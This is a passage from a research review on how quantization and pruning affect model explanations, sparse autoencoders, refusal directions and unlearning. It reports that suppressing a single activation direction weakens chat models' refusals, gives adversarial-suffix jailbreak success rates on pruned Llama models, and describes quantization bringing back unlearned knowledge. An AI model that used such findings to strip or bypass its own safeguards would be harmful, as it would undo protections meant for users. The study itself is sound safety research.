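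The predictions may also have changed in some respects. In the example image that Rabbi and colleagues show, EfficientNet-B0's confidence drops from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits. The label stays the same, but the network is now almost undecided, which could change the heatmap because a heatmap explains the confidence as well as the label. LIME's heatmaps for MobileNetV2 were also poor before quantization, so changes in them are weak evidence about the network's reasons. The network's confidence averaged 0.81 while the researchers removed the highlighted regions step by step and 0.87 while they restored them, whereas a good heatmap would give a much lower figure for removal than for restoration.

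*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tests how quantization affects language models' explanations of their own answers. When the models explained an answer by naming the words that had influenced it, quantization made the explanations less faithful on average, and the decline was larger in smaller models.

Sparse autoencoders seem to carry over better to compressed models. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned half of the weights in GPT-2 small and in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. They applied autoencoders trained on the original models to the pruned ones. At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original autoencoder accounted for 86.7% of the variation in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. An autoencoder trained on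 the pruned model accounted for 88.3%. For the attention output, the figures were 80.2% and 85.9%.

The results for the feed-forward output are less reliable. The table lists the pruned model's loss without any autoencoder as 5.06 in the old autoencoder's column and 3.13 in the others, although this loss should not depend on the autoencoder. All the scores also come from pruned models, so they do not show how much better the old autoencoder fitted before pruning.

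These findings do not contradict the heatmap study, because the two studies used different models, compression methods and measurements. Rabbi and colleagues quantized image classifiers, and Gupte and colleagues pruned language models. An autoencoder lists the features present in a network's activity, while a heatmap estimates how much each part of the input affects the answer. Suppose a network computes its answer as $0.9A + 0.1B$ from two features, and compression changes this to $0.1A + 0.9B$. When the features are equally strong, the answer stays the same and the old autoencoder still finds both, but the answer now depends mainly on $B$ instead of $A$. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to measure each feature's effect on the same model's output before and after compression.

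### Refusals that survive and knowledge that returns

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that this refusal depends largely on a single direction in the models' internal activity. Suppressing activity along this direction makes models refuse less, and adding to it makes them refuse even harmless requests. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for this direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

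Every compressed model still had a refusal direction. Quantization barely changed it, leaving a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.99 (1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one). After pruning, the similarity was between 0.34 and 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili suggest this is why earlier studies had found quantized models to be safer than pruned ones.

Their own results for pruned models do not fit this explanation well. They used two pruning methods. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input on some sample text, called calibration data, and removes the weights with the lowest products. The calibration data consisted either of harmful requests that a model had refused or of ordinary instructions with safety-related ones filtered out. The last two columns show how often attacks that add a misleading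 string to a harmful request succeeded:

| Model and pruning method | Similarity to original direction | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Wanda, refusals | 0.35 | 9% | 13% |
| Llama-2, Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 9% | 24% |
| Llama-2, magnitude | 0.34 | 9% | 35% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, refusals | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3, Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 1% | 13% |

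If a shift in the direction caused the loss of safety, the models with the larger shift should be less safe. With Wanda, the opposite happened in both models.

The similarity figures may also overstate how much pruning changed. The search for the direction considers many layers and token positions and picks the most effective one. In all four pruned models with a similarity below 0.9, it picked a different layer or position than in the original. A low similarity may therefore mean only that two places in the network were about equally effective and pruning changed which one ranked first. In the attack figures, any reply without the usual refusal phrases counts as a success for the attacker, so a badly damaged model that writes nonsense would count as unsafe.

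Chhabra and Khalili partly repaired the pruned models by strengthening the original direction in the weights of a single layer. This cut some attack success rates by up to 41%, for example from 24% to about 14%, and changed scores on ordinary tests by at most two percentage points. The result fits earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who found that the parts of a model responsible for safety are sparse and low-rank. A small edit can therefore strengthen refusal, but this does not measure how much safety training originally changed the model.

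The survival of refusal under quantization is even weaker evidence about how large a change to the weights refusal depends on. Chhabra and Khalili give a compression rate of 50% for all their methods, which means 8 bits per weight for a 16-bit model. Rounding to 8 bits barely disturbs a model, so even a very small change to the weights would probably survive it.

Unlearning seems more fragile. It is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private information, while keeping its other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantizing a model after unlearning can bring back much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. Rounding the weights cannot add facts, so unlearning must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it from them. The displacement that Hoang and colleagues proposed clearly occurs here,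 though unlearning causes it rather than compression.

Rounding a model's weights can restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. The usual explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities, so most weights round to the same values as before. That is probably true of most weights, but it does not fully explain the result. Suppose unlearning moves each weight by a hundredth of the gap between two allowed values. About 99 weights in 100 then round to the same value as before, while the remaining one moves by the whole gap, a hundred times as far as unlearning had moved it. Rounding therefore preserves the average change across many weights but adds a lot of noise. If the knowledge still returns, the suppression must be more sensitive to this noise than the knowledge is.

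A small change to the weights can take many bits to describe. A tiny random change to every weight takes billions of bits, while an instruction to double every weight in one layer takes only a few, even though it changes millions of weights a lot. The unlearning result suggests that the change is small or fragile, but does not show that it has a short description.

To compare refusal with unlearning fairly, researchers would need to train one copy of a model to refuse and another to unlearn, then round the weights of both to the same series of precisions. If refusal survived at precisions where the suppressed knowledge came back, the two kinds of training would differ in more than how much they change the weights.

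### What the order of loss depends on

If the order in which abilities disappear showed how a model stores them, it should be roughly the same for every compression method. In the distilled Llama model with 8 billion weights, it was not:

| Compression | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Half the weights pruned | 6.7% | 61.7% | 79.6% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 11.1% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
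| 3 bits, GPTAQ | 7.8% | 65.5% | 57.2% |
| 3 bits, ANY3 | 3.3% | 50.1% | 34.9% |

All four methods destroyed most of the model's ability to do competition mathematics. Pruning left its score on Temporal Sequences almost intact, while ANY3 reduced it to close to the 25% expected from guessing. Someone who had only pruned the model would conclude that it stores this skill very robustly.

The form of the rounding error, not just its size, affects how much knowledge a model loses. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* compared rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same power. Rounding removed less knowledge than the noise if the activations were first rotated, which mixes their values together, and more if they were not.

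The calibration data, the sample text used to guide pruning, can change which abilities are damaged most, even when the pruning method stays the same. When Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama-2 with Wanda using refusals as the sample text, the model scored 68.5% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and 36.0% on school science questions. With ordinary instructions, it scored 64.5% and 40.5%. Wanda keeps the weights that the model uses heavily when processing the sample text, so the choice of text partly determines which abilities survive. It also affected how well the models resisted attacks.

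The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues observe that models fail sooner on harder tests, which could happen even if compression damaged every skill equally. Suppose compression raises the chance of an error at each step of reasoning from 0.5% to 2%. Accuracy on a one-step question falls from 99.5% to 98%. On a problem with 100 steps, where any error is fatal, it falls from 61% to 13%. The same ability therefore seems much more fragile when it is tested on long problems.

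MuSiQue has a similar difficulty, because its questions require a model to recall facts and combine them. To separate these abilities, one could ask a compressed model each question twice, once from memory and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. If only the answers from memory got worse, compression would have damaged recall. Repeating this with several compression methods and sets of calibration data would show whether the damage reflects how the model stores facts or only how it was compressed.
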